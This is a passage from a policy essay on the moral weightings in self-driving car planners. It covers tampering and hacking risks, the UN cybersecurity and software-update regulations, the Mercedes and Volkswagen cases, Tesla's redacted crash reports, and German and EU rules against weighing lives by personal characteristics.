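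Winfield grouped owners with support engineers in his list of risks, but mistakes and deliberate changes need different remedies. In a 2018 Robohub article, he imagined ethical rules stored in a form that users could read and edit, where one wrong value might take a robot outside its ethical envelope. Forgetting to reset a value could do the same. If a parent turned the Ethical Knob to 0.8 for one trip with a child and never turned it back, the car would keep weighting its passenger's life four times as heavily as a stranger's. A setting that returns to its default whenever the car starts, as Tesla's European speed offset now does, would limit the mistake to one trip.

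A reset does little to stop an owner who wants the selfish setting, because the owner will select it again. The remedy is to remove the setting if the maker's menu offers it, or to use technical or legal measures if the owner has bypassed the maker's limits. In both cases, the owner's change usually affects one car, and an owner who rides in that car has a strong reason not to make it crash.

An outsider may have no such reason. Winfield ranked hacking as the most serious risk because fixed rules would not stop it and one attack could turn a whole fleet into "lethal weapons". He ranked the risks by how bad the worst case would be and did not estimate how likely each one is. Mistakes are probably far more common than attacks on a fleet.

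The ranking is slightly less clear for robotaxis. An operator normally gives all its cars the same software, so a technician's wrong value could reach as many cars as an intruder's. Unlike an intruder, though, the technician would want to correct it.

### Two American precedents

In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software fix, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, after researchers used the internet to turn off the engine of a moving car (Fortune, 2015; copy of NHTSA's file, *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*). The researchers demonstrated the attack on one car, but the recall had to cover every model with the same weakness, which supports Winfield's point about fleets.

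Fiat Chrysler had at first offered the fix as a software upgrade and stressed that nobody had unlawfully hacked one of its vehicles in the real world (The Christian Science Monitor, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*). NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, said the agency had encouraged the recall (Tom's Guide, *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix*). The company's letter to owners, *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, then described the weakness as a safety defect because an intruder could have caused a crash without warning. In September the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles to protect their radio software and still knew of no injuries.

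A weakness can therefore count as a safety defect before any criminal has used it, just as Tesla's rolling-stop feature did before any known crash. NHTSA could likewise press for a recall if outsiders were able to change a car's ethics settings. The argument would be easy to make if the change stopped the car from braking for pedestrians, but harder if it moved the car 20 cm closer to cyclists.

The other precedent concerns owners. In June 2018, NHTSA sent a cease and desist letter to a company whose product disabled a Tesla safety feature that warns drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the company had ten days to certify that it had stopped marketing, selling and distributing the product in the United States. The agency could act because it regulates such accessories as motor vehicle equipment. It objected that the product could endanger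 other road users as well as the company's customers.

That objection would apply even more strongly to a product that made an ethics setting more selfish, since its purpose would be to put other people at greater risk. But the letter was addressed to a seller, and stopping sales does not remove devices that owners have already bought or prevent owners from changing the software without buying anything.

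### Has anyone attacked a car's moral rules?

Neither precedent involved moral rules. The Jeep recall was meant to protect the engine, the steering and other systems, and the 2018 product affected a warning. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019), a review of ethical problems in connected devices, discusses hackable vehicles and moral dilemmas under one heading, but its example of a hacked car is again the Jeep. Winfield mentioned only that well-meaning researchers had hacked cars.

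WardsAuto, citing a security company's study, reported that in mid-2025 attackers took remote control of car functions such as ignition and door locks and demanded ransoms from the owners. Security companies have an interest in making the threat look large, but the incident is a plausible extension of what researchers showed in 2015.

*Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026), a January report for the US Department of Transportation, describes growing threats to the sensors, communication links, cloud services and AI models of connected and automated vehicles. The threats to AI models are the most relevant here, because a planner that learned to drive from recordings has its values in its AI model. In April, a UN task force on vehicle cybersecurity considered proposals on the remote operation of automated driving systems, according to its minutes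 on GlobalAutoRegs.

These sources contain no record of an attack on a car's moral rules. Winfield's worst case is a prediction based on attacks on other functions. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because few cars, if any, have had an explicit ethics setting to attack, and a small change in a weight would be much harder to notice than an engine that stops on the motorway.

### Protections and their limits

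The simplest protection is to give users no settings to change. Winfield thought that fixed rules, which neither users nor support engineers could change, were the best guard against bad choices by either. Fixed rules would also rule out personal ethics settings, including the limited ones that Formosa would allow. Supporters of a mandatory ethics setting therefore have a security argument that does not depend on Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma.

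The manufacturer must be able to change even a fixed rule, because it has to correct errors in cars it has already sold. The route for these corrections also needs protection, and Winfield's other two suggestions apply to it. The first is strong encryption, so that only someone with the key can access the rules. The second is authentication, in which the robot contacts a secure server to confirm that its rules are genuine. In the version Winfield described for Robohub in 2016, the server sends back a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which the robot uses to switch on its ethical functions.

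Winfield considered both methods feasible but doubted in 2018 that they would deter the most determined hackers, especially those willing to steal the keys. A server can confirm that a car has the rules its maker approved, but this doesn't help if the maker approved harmful rules.

Both methods suit a short list of written rules. If the planner is a neural network instead, engineers would have to authenticate the whole network. They could then tell whether anyone had altered it since approval, but not what values it had learned.

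### What should the car do when the check fails?

In Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint, a robot that cannot authenticate its rules is disabled, but in Winfield's 2018 post it loses only its ethics and carries on without explicit ethical behaviour. Neither text explains its choice.

Disabling the robot is the safer response for a 60 cm humanoid in a laboratory, but a car that shuts down on a motorway is a hazard, and an ordinary server fault could strand a whole fleet. Letting the car drive on without its ethical rules avoids this, but the car would still be distributing risk. If engineers removed all the risk terms from the Munich planner, only comfort and progress would remain, so the car would choose its path without regard to anyone's safety. Driving on without the ethical rules makes sense only if they are an extra layer on a car that is already safe, as the Ethical Layer was added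 to the robot's ordinary controller.

If the car checked its rules before each trip, it could refuse to set off while it was still parked. If a check failed during the trip, the car could return to the last approved rules, provided that it had kept a trustworthy copy. The UN's rules on software updates require something similar when a wireless update fails. The manufacturer must ensure that the car can either restore the previous version or enter a "safe state", meaning a mode without unreasonable risk. This requirement concerns failed updates, so authorities would not have to apply it to failed ethics checks.

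### UN Regulation 155: protecting the car

Two UN regulations already do part of the work that Winfield left to regulators, although neither mentions ethics.

The first, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cybersecurity and requires two approvals. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is how the whole company identifies, tests for and responds to threats. The system has to cover a model from development until the last car of that type is off the road, as well as risks from suppliers. The certificate lasts up to three years.

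The manufacturer then needs approval for each type of vehicle. For this it must:

- carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat on a list in the regulation;
- protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works;
- enable the vehicle to detect and prevent attacks, and to keep data that investigators can use afterwards.

A national approval authority, such as RDW, or a technical service checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. If the risk assessment is incomplete or the testing inadequate, the authority must refuse approval. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the manufacturer's certificate.

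In practice, this assessment is more like an audit than a crash test. The British approval authority examines a manufacturer's management systems and interviews people involved, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Great Britain began applying it to new types in June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the security company VicOne.

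The regulation's list of threats includes misuse by the company's own staff, attackers tricking people into helping them, and falsified settings for key functions, such as brake data. An ethics setting would plausibly belong in the last group, because it affects when and for whom the car brakes. If so, the manufacturer has to protect it against unauthorised changes. But the regulation doesn't require the setting to be fair, so a car that valued its passenger 99 times as highly as a pedestrian could comply if that number were secure.

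The United States relies much more on voluntary action. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is a set of voluntary best practices, Automotive Fleet reported. In 2024 the agency was still asking for clearer authority to issue rules and stronger penalties for people who hack cars, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Auto regulator highlights cyber efforts, policy needs amid recall* (2024). NHTSA can support a recall after someone finds a weakness, as it did in 2015, whereas Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to look for weaknesses before sale.

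### UN Regulation 156: when an update needs approval

The second regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers software updates. Like the first, it requires a company certificate, valid for up to three years, and an approval for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must show that it protects updates from tampering, checks that they work, and can identify the software version in each approved system. It must also be able to tell the user, before installing an update, about any changes to what the car does. For example, Tesla would have to be able to tell drivers beforehand if an update made the Hurry profile slower.

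An update does not automatically need new approval. The manufacturer first assesses whether the update affects an approved system, adds or switches on a function that was absent or disabled when the car was approved, or alters any other function or parameter defined in legislation. It has to consider whether:

- the documents behind the approval need changing;
- the test results no longer cover the modified vehicle;
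- a change to the car's functions affects its approval.

UNECE specifies that the manufacturer must notify the authority if a modification affects the car's technical performance or the required documents. The authority may then decide that the existing approval still covers the car, or demand a new test report.

The weakness is that the manufacturer first decides whether an update is important enough to report. The authority must review these decisions periodically, particularly when the manufacturer chose not to report, but it may check only a sample. A manufacturer that wrongly considered a change unimportant might therefore install it in every car long before an official looked at it.

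### Would a changed setting count as an update?

In the English wording reproduced in UN (2021), the regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters". A cost function's weights are configuration parameters in the ordinary sense, so a manufacturer issues an update when it sends out new software with different weights, but a driver who turns a dial does not, because the software version stays the same. The regulation does not mention ethics settings or driving styles, so the table gives the most natural reading of its text.

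| Change | Is it an update? | Does the authority need to assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver picks another setting from the menu | No | No, if the approval covered every setting on the menu |
| The maker raises the top speed of a driving-style setting | Yes | Probably, because speed is likely to appear in the tests or documents |
| The maker gives cyclists' safety less weight | Yes | Only if the change affects the car's approved performance, which the maker judges first |
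| The maker adds a personal ethics setting | Yes | Very probably, because the car gains a function it did not have when approved |
| An owner or intruder alters a weight without permission | No | It is a security matter under Regulation 155 |

The nearest real example to the second row is the cut in Tesla's European speed offset, which RDW approved without amending its approval documents.

The third row is the most worrying for people outside the car. If no approval test measures how much room a car leaves a cyclist, a manufacturer could reduce that room and honestly conclude that every test result still applied. Regulators could address this by adding such distances to the approval tests, without having to read the cost function.

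Governments are still revising the rules. A proposal of May 2026 would add software identification provisions to UN regulations including Regulation 171 on driver assistance systems and Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping (GlobalAutoRegs lists them all). Manufacturers would have to tell the testing body which hardware and software influence a system's performance. Regulation 156 already provides for identification numbers that an inspector can read from the car, and a revised version would require one for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. An inspector could tell from the number that approved software had changed, but would need other evidence to find out whether the car now drove closer to cyclists.

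Governments have also disagreed about who should check the manufacturer. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a company's management system and another had approved its vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. It proposed in March that one authority do both. The United Kingdom replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. The two countries joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a new proposal in May, and the UN group was still reviewing proposals on the subject in September, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

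## What manufacturers decide without public disclosure

The manufacturer usually chooses how much weight a car gives to each person's safety and to delay, and it also judges whether a change to those weights is worth reporting to the authorities. Its engineers either write the cost function or pick the recordings from which a planner learns. In the second case, even the engineers may have no rule they can read. Buyers see a brochure and a menu, regulators mostly see documents and test results, and pedestrians see only the car. None of them normally finds out how much a cyclist's safety counts against a passenger's, or against ten seconds of delay.

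### The customer is inside the car

Manufacturers have a reason to favour the passenger because the passenger is also the customer, as Contissa and colleagues pointed out in defending their dial. They also imagined manufacturers selling cars preset in different modes, so that customers could choose an egoistic or an altruistic car when buying instead of turning a dial.

Carmakers could compete on how strongly their cars favor passengers only if buyers knew how the software weighs passengers' safety against other people's. A secret preference for passengers attracts no buyers, so the commercial reason for having one is weaker than it first appears. Makers compete on what customers can see, such as the American government's star ratings, which have traditionally measured how well a car protects the people inside it.

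Passengers also notice speed and comfort, and this probably puts more pressure on manufacturers to adjust the weights than fear of a fatal dilemma does. A car that waits behind every cyclist feels slow on every trip. An engineer who responds to complaints by reducing the passing distance saves the customer time but puts the cyclist at greater risk, perhaps without thinking of it as an ethical decision.

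Manufacturers also have reason to protect pedestrians, because a company whose cars often injured them would soon face lawsuits, recalls or the loss of its operating permits. But these penalties depend on somebody noticing, and a company may never face one for programming its cars to drive as little as 20 cm closer to cyclists.

### What Mercedes said in 2016

One carmaker, Mercedes-Benz, briefly seemed to reveal its choice. According to Motor Authority, *Car and Driver* reported on 7 October 2016 that the company had decided its self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. At the Paris motor show, the magazine had interviewed Christoph von Hugo, who managed the company's driver assistance and active safety systems. *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) quotes him as saying, "Save the one in the car."

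Von Hugo argued that a car should save the people it can certainly save, because what happens next to the people spared by sacrificing the passenger is uncertain. This is a fair point about crashes, but it does not justify always putting the passenger first. Suppose that protecting the passenger would certainly save one life, while swerving would kill the passenger and give each of two pedestrians a 60% chance of survival. Swerving would save 1.2 lives on average, so an impartial planner would swerve despite the uncertainty.

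Within two weeks, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, denied the report. In a statement reproduced in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, Daimler said that neither software nor the people who write it may "weigh the value of human lives". Daimler added that it had never made a decision in favour of occupants, that German law would not allow one, and that von Hugo had been misquoted.

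Von Hugo probably said the words attributed to him. Carsales' *Save the driver, says Benz* and Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* printed the same words. All three reports may come from a single interview, so they only weakly confirm each other, but *Car and Driver* had not heard of any error when Jalopnik asked.

The broad policy is more doubtful, because the magazine was paraphrasing when it wrote that all future Level 4 and Level 5 Mercedes cars would give priority to their occupants. Von Hugo's own sentence began with the condition "If all you know for sure is that one death can be prevented", and Daimler complained that the magazine had left out some of his words. The magazine could easily have turned a remark about what to do under uncertainty into a company policy.

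Daimler's denial is harder to check because no such car was on sale and nobody outside the company could read its software. Germany had no statute in 2016 on how a driverless car should behave in a crash, so the company was presumably relying on general constitutional and criminal law. The denial may have been a sincere statement about dilemmas, but it cannot be true of everyday driving, where all planning software distributes risk. The "risk-avoiding operating strategy" Daimler described still requires somebody to decide whose risk the car avoids first.

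Jalopnik thought either choice would hurt Mercedes. A luxury brand that protects its customers over pedestrians sounds monstrous, and few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them for strangers. Saying nothing is therefore the safest commercial choice, and the reaction to one interview probably taught other carmakers this.

### The Volkswagen comparison

Winfield had a more deliberate kind of secrecy in mind when he compared unethical robots to Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test.

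Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but Californian officials retested them and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and fully switched on the emission controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion. Two of its employees went to prison there.

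Winfield wrote on Robohub that he saw no technical way to stop an unscrupulous manufacturer, but he considered the reputational damage from being found out "undoubtedly a significant disincentive". Volkswagen's emissions case only partly supports this. Seven makers of lorry engines settled American claims about similar software in 1998, at a total cost of around $1 billion, yet Volkswagen began selling cars with its own version a decade later.

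The damage to Volkswagen's reputation also seems to have been smaller than the legal cost. The group sold a record 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, the year after the scandal broke, and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. Fines, buybacks and prison sentences are a more convincing deterrent than damage to reputation. Daimler agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion over American claims about its diesel emissions, without admitting wrongdoing. Most of the cars involved were already on the road by September 2015, so the case shows little about whether Volkswagen's punishment deterred anyone.

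Neither a large verdict over driver assistance nor the publicity around it made Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, more cautious about describing the company's cars. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its older driver assistance system, and ordered it to pay more than $200 million. Days later, Musk announced that "Teslas can drive themselves!", according to *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), a strongly critical Techdirt article.

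The comparison with Volkswagen fails in a more basic way because nitrogen oxide emissions have a legal limit. Researchers could measure a car's exhaust and check the result against that limit. If they found that one make of car passed cyclists 20 cm closer than another, most places would have no corresponding limit to check it against. The maker could reply that its cars have fewer crashes overall, and the dispute would be about ethics, with no obvious violation to punish.

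Volkswagen also had to deceive the authorities, which was a crime and left emails for investigators to follow. A carmaker with a selfish weighting doesn't have to deceive anyone if no authority asks about it. The car can behave the same way in the test and on the road, and the company can truthfully say that the car passed.

Exposure might still work where the public finds a weighting shocking. A leaked file that valued a passenger at 99 pedestrians would be a scandal in any country. Fear of such a scandal could lead a company to choose a fairer number, but it could equally lead the company to keep the number secret or avoid writing one down. In 1977, the magazine *Mother Jones* published an internal Ford document that weighed the cost of safer fuel systems against deaths valued at about $200,000 each. The figure came from the government's own estimates, but that did little to protect Ford's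 reputation.

### Redacted crash reports

Outsiders who cannot read the weights can try to infer them from crashes, but American crash data has large gaps. A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of impact, including those in which someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla's customers probably drive far more miles with such systems than anyone else's, so the high share is not alarming in itself.

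In nearly all of these reports, Tesla has blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions. Tesla is withholding these details only from the public, since NHTSA can read the full reports.

Electrek matched the remaining details, such as the town, the month, the time and the speed, to local news of fatal crashes. It had identified nine by mid-October 2026, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three in November. In two of the nine, a Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane at night, and another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. These two crashes happened in Florida and Arizona, less than four weeks apart in October 2025, according to *Tesla's driver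 assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on and the speed was zero.

An active system did not necessarily cause the crash, and a driver might have stopped the car for some other reason. The description might show the cause, and the software version would show whether the two cars shared a fault. Without them, the public cannot tell a defect from a coincidence. Even complete reports would reveal little about moral weights, but a pattern of harm to cyclists or pedestrians would first appear in them.

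Tesla has been more open about its robotaxis, though only after criticism. In May 2026 it released descriptions of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported from July 2025 to March 2026 (Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*). In several, another vehicle ran into a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a construction barricade. Tesla had withheld this evidence for months, although most of it was in the company's favour. Winfield's argument about reputation may have had some effect here, since the redactions had become embarrassing.

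The regulator may also have incomplete information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, explains that the agency opened an audit because the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions about the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in November 2026, but that the public version of the reply contained no information. In Europe, the Dutch authority sealed its safety review of FSD at Tesla's request, according to Popa.

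### Why companies want secrecy

Tesla supplied data on eight crashes and asked the agency to keep all the marked material private. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to the agency's chief counsel on 9 March, Tesla argued that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record and send, and how the company investigates incidents.

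Tesla made a similar argument in court after *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the crash data. It said rivals could use the data to judge how well each software version worked and perhaps count the crashes linked to each system (Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*). Rivals would also get free access to lessons that Tesla had spent a great deal of money to learn, according to The Drive.

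These are serious reasons to protect source code and detailed sensor records. They are weaker reasons to withhold written descriptions of crashes, because Tesla's competitors publish theirs and still compete. Publishing the number of crashes for each software version would harm Tesla commercially, but it would also benefit the public by giving safety researchers data they want.

The court nevertheless accepted much of Tesla's argument on 25 March 2026. It let NHTSA withhold Tesla's crash descriptions and version data, but not the information from other manufacturers (FOIA Advisor, *Court opinions*, 2026). The court found that the agency had not shown that releasing the field on the approved operating area would harm Tesla (FOIA Advisor, 2026; Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

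Under the court's test, information is confidential if the company usually keeps it private, whatever the rest of the industry does, so Tesla's past secrecy helped to justify withholding more. NHTSA had also "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, which gave the company grounds to rely on the agency's assurances. An earlier ruling, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), had required people who claim that withheld information is already public to point to specific published material that duplicates it. Leaks and news stories about similar information are not enough.

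A better reason for keeping moral weights private is that publishing them might help someone exploit or alter them. But regulators could inspect the weights in confidence, and a company could publish data on how its cars behave, such as the average distance they leave a cyclist, without releasing any code.

### The senators' letter on Tesla's statistics

Companies do publish figures that flatter them. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving. The letter, published by Senator Markey's office and based largely on the Reuters investigation, identifies four problems:

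- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are less severe.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds.
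- It relied on data that cars send automatically, so a crash that destroyed the transmitter might never appear.

The first problem alone could make Teslas look much safer than other cars. Suppose the two groups are equally safe, and over the same distance each has ten crashes that need a tow truck, four of which set off an airbag. Comparing Tesla's four with the other group's ten would make Tesla look 60% safer. The five-second rule matters because a driver who sees the car doing something dangerous may take control ten seconds before the impact, and Tesla would then leave the crash out of FSD's record.

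The senators also blamed NHTSA. The agency does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so nobody can turn its crash counts into rates. It does not check the safety statistics that companies advertise. NHTSA has described its reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way of comparing companies. That purpose is reasonable, but it leaves the public with no official comparison.

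The most useful proposal for people outside the car was that companies should also report traffic violations and dangerous incidents involving pedestrians, cyclists and school buses, even when nobody crashes. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so reports of them could show years earlier than injury figures that a car leaves cyclists too little room. The senators also wanted companies to report mileage, crash severity, road type and the method behind any public safety claim.

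The senators overstated the redactions when they asked in their letter why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. The driver assistance reports still give the place, month and speed, and Tesla had already released the robotaxi descriptions in May. The senators asked for answers by 6 July, but it is unclear whether the agency replied.

### Voluntary standards

Winfield hoped ethical standards would help well-meaning manufacturers where fear of exposure did not. On Robohub, he named BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, and a series of standards that the IEEE, an international engineering association, was then preparing.

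BS 8611, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, treats ethical harm much as engineers treat physical hazards. The designer lists what could go wrong, such as deception, loss of privacy or excessive trust in the machine, then assesses each risk and reduces it. A carmaker following the guide might list "leaves cyclists less room in order to save time" as a hazard and record how it dealt with the problem. A company cannot be certified against BS 8611 because it is guidance, not a specification.

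Winfield chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a transparency standard published in 2022. The standard sets out levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for five audiences: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a low level requires little more than clear documentation, while a higher one requires a way to ask the machine why it did something. An assessor can test whether a system reaches a given level, but the standard does not specify which level a car must reach. The IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme for ethical AI with its own transparency criteria, so a CertifAIEd mark does not certify compliance with IEEE 7001.

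ISO 39003, published in 2023, is the only one of the three written specifically for autonomous vehicles. It lists ethical questions that designers should consider when deciding how a vehicle will make safety decisions. It does not prescribe answers or a method for reaching them, and because it is guidance, it contains no requirements for a certifier to test. It also applies only to Level 5 vehicles, which do not exist yet, so a robotaxi company could ignore it without departing from its terms.

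No large carmaker or robotaxi company appears to have announced that it follows any of the three. Some may use them internally, but pedestrians cannot rely on that without a public commitment. IEEE 7001 would be the most useful for outsiders, because a company could claim a particular level of transparency to the public and someone else could check the claim. It would still allow a selfish weighting if the maker disclosed it. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to volunteer such openness, but a city could require it before allowing a robotaxi fleet on its streets, and an insurer could require it before covering one.

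## What the law requires and what has been proposed

In Germany and the EU, a few sentences of binding law limit how a driverless car may choose between lives. Other governments mostly regulate how safely the car must drive and let the manufacturer decide whose safety comes first when protecting one person endangers another. Nearly all of these rules cover only automated driving systems. Driver assistance systems, including Tesla's, fall under separate rules such as UN Regulation 171.

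### Germany's 20 rules of 2017

Germany asked an ethics commission for advice before it wrote its law on driverless cars. The members included former constitutional judges, ethicists and representatives of religious denominations, and in June 2017 they published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. For crashes that a car can no longer avoid, they recommended that:

- the car protect people before animals and property;
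- the software make no distinction by personal features, such as age, sex or physical and mental constitution;
- nobody offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable;
- people who create the risk by travelling not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

The rule on numbers looks contradictory, because a car programmed to reduce injuries will sometimes have to hit one person instead of three. The commission explained that such programming could be acceptable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. The shift towards cyclists in the lane-position example would fail this condition, because it reduces total crashes but increases crashes with cyclists. Many better rules would also fail it, since hardly any change in how a car drives helps everyone by the same amount.

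The reluctance to count lives comes from German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The commission likewise thought that no program could make a choice between two lives that was beyond ethical doubt.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

The commission could only advise, but in July 2021 some of its advice became law through an amendment to the Road Traffic Act. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), section 1e requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If some damage is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to human life. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

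A car that followed the Moral Machine participants' preference for saving the young would therefore break German law.

In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) complained that the Act is less detailed than the rules of the commission, of which Lütge had been a member. The Act does not define "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether a car may choose to hit a jaywalker instead of someone who is obeying the law. It also does not settle whether the car may consider how many people are on each side. Kriebitz and colleagues thought it plausible, given the constitutional court's rulings, that the Act forbids offsetting lives, but they wanted the public sector to state this clearly and not leave the question to companies.

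These gaps affect published designs. The Munich planner can give less weight to road users who caused the danger, which would be unlawful in a dilemma if breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic. The same difficulty arises with motorcycle helmets. A helmet is equipment, not a bodily trait, so a car that hit a rider with a helmet instead of one without might comply with section 1e.

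Section 1e does not expressly forbid a preference for passengers either. Sitting in the car is hardly a personal characteristic like age or sex. The commission's rule about people who have no part in the journey would have protected a pedestrian from such a preference, but section 1e does not include that rule.

The lawmakers did consider passengers elsewhere. A driverless car that can't continue safely or legally has to put itself into a "minimal-risk state", which usually means stopping in a safe place. In the government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), this state was meant to protect other road users and third parties. The Act's definition, as Kriebitz and colleagues quote it, also covers the vehicle's occupants.

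The bill also contained one of the few legal provisions that guard against mistakes by support engineers, a risk on Winfield's list. A technical supervisor, who may be far away, can switch the car off or order a manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the car must not carry it out and must go into the minimal-risk state instead.

### How Germany checks the rule

The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves each model under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that contains the technical detail. The car must detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects, weigh the risks to everything the law protects, and choose a suitable manoeuvre. A planner that counted only the risk to its own car, like the first one simulated by Tolksdorf and colleagues, would not meet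 this requirement.

The German ordinance already sets one of the planner's parameters. When the car predicts what other vehicles will do, it must assume that they can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. A vehicle braking that hard from 50 km/h stops in just under 10 metres, so the figure affects how much distance a cautious car keeps from the vehicle ahead. The parameter is a physical assumption and does not determine how much value the planner places on anyone's safety.

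Manufacturers must give the KBA access to their software and algorithms if it asks. After the original approval, they also need the KBA's approval for any later change before they use it. This second requirement is stricter than UN Regulation 156, because a company that changed its software to give less weight to cyclists' safety could not decide for itself that the change was unimportant.

The KBA must revoke an approval if an unapproved change means the car no longer meets the conditions, or if the manufacturer falsified test results or withheld essential data, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. It can suspend the approval while it investigates. Under the government's bill, a manufacturer's appeal would not delay a revocation. A company that broke the moral rule could therefore lose the right to run its whole fleet in Germany, which would probably cost it far more than a fine.

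An official who read the algorithms would learn little about an end-to-end planner, so they would still have to test how the car behaves. The law covers only Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas, so it does not apply to most cars on German roads.

### The EU's rule on passengers and everyone else

The EU adopted a similar ban the following year in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. Unlike section 1e, the regulation also provides that the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of people inside.

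On the Ethical Knob, a setting of 0.6, which favours the passenger, would break the rule. An equal setting of 0.5 would comply, and so would 0.3, because the regulation does not stop a car from putting the people outside first. Contissa and colleagues left the legal limit on selfishness to regulators, and for these vehicles the EU has in effect already set it at equal weight for passengers and people outside. A general policy of "Save the one in the car", the words that Mercedes's manager used in 2016, would be illegal in such a vehicle.

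The ban is much weaker in ordinary traffic, because it appears in the part of the regulation on emergencies. For normal driving, the regulation requires the car to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users but sets no figure for how much room a cyclist should get. The general safety test adds little protection, because it defines an unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle. On the most natural reading, a fleet that injured more cyclists could still pass if it saved enough people in cars, although the Commission's expert group had advised against allowing this two years earlier.

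The ban also applies to the rules in the software, not to the results on the road. A pedestrian detector that misses children twice as often as adults contains no weighting by age, so a car that used it could comply with the ban and still put children at greater risk.

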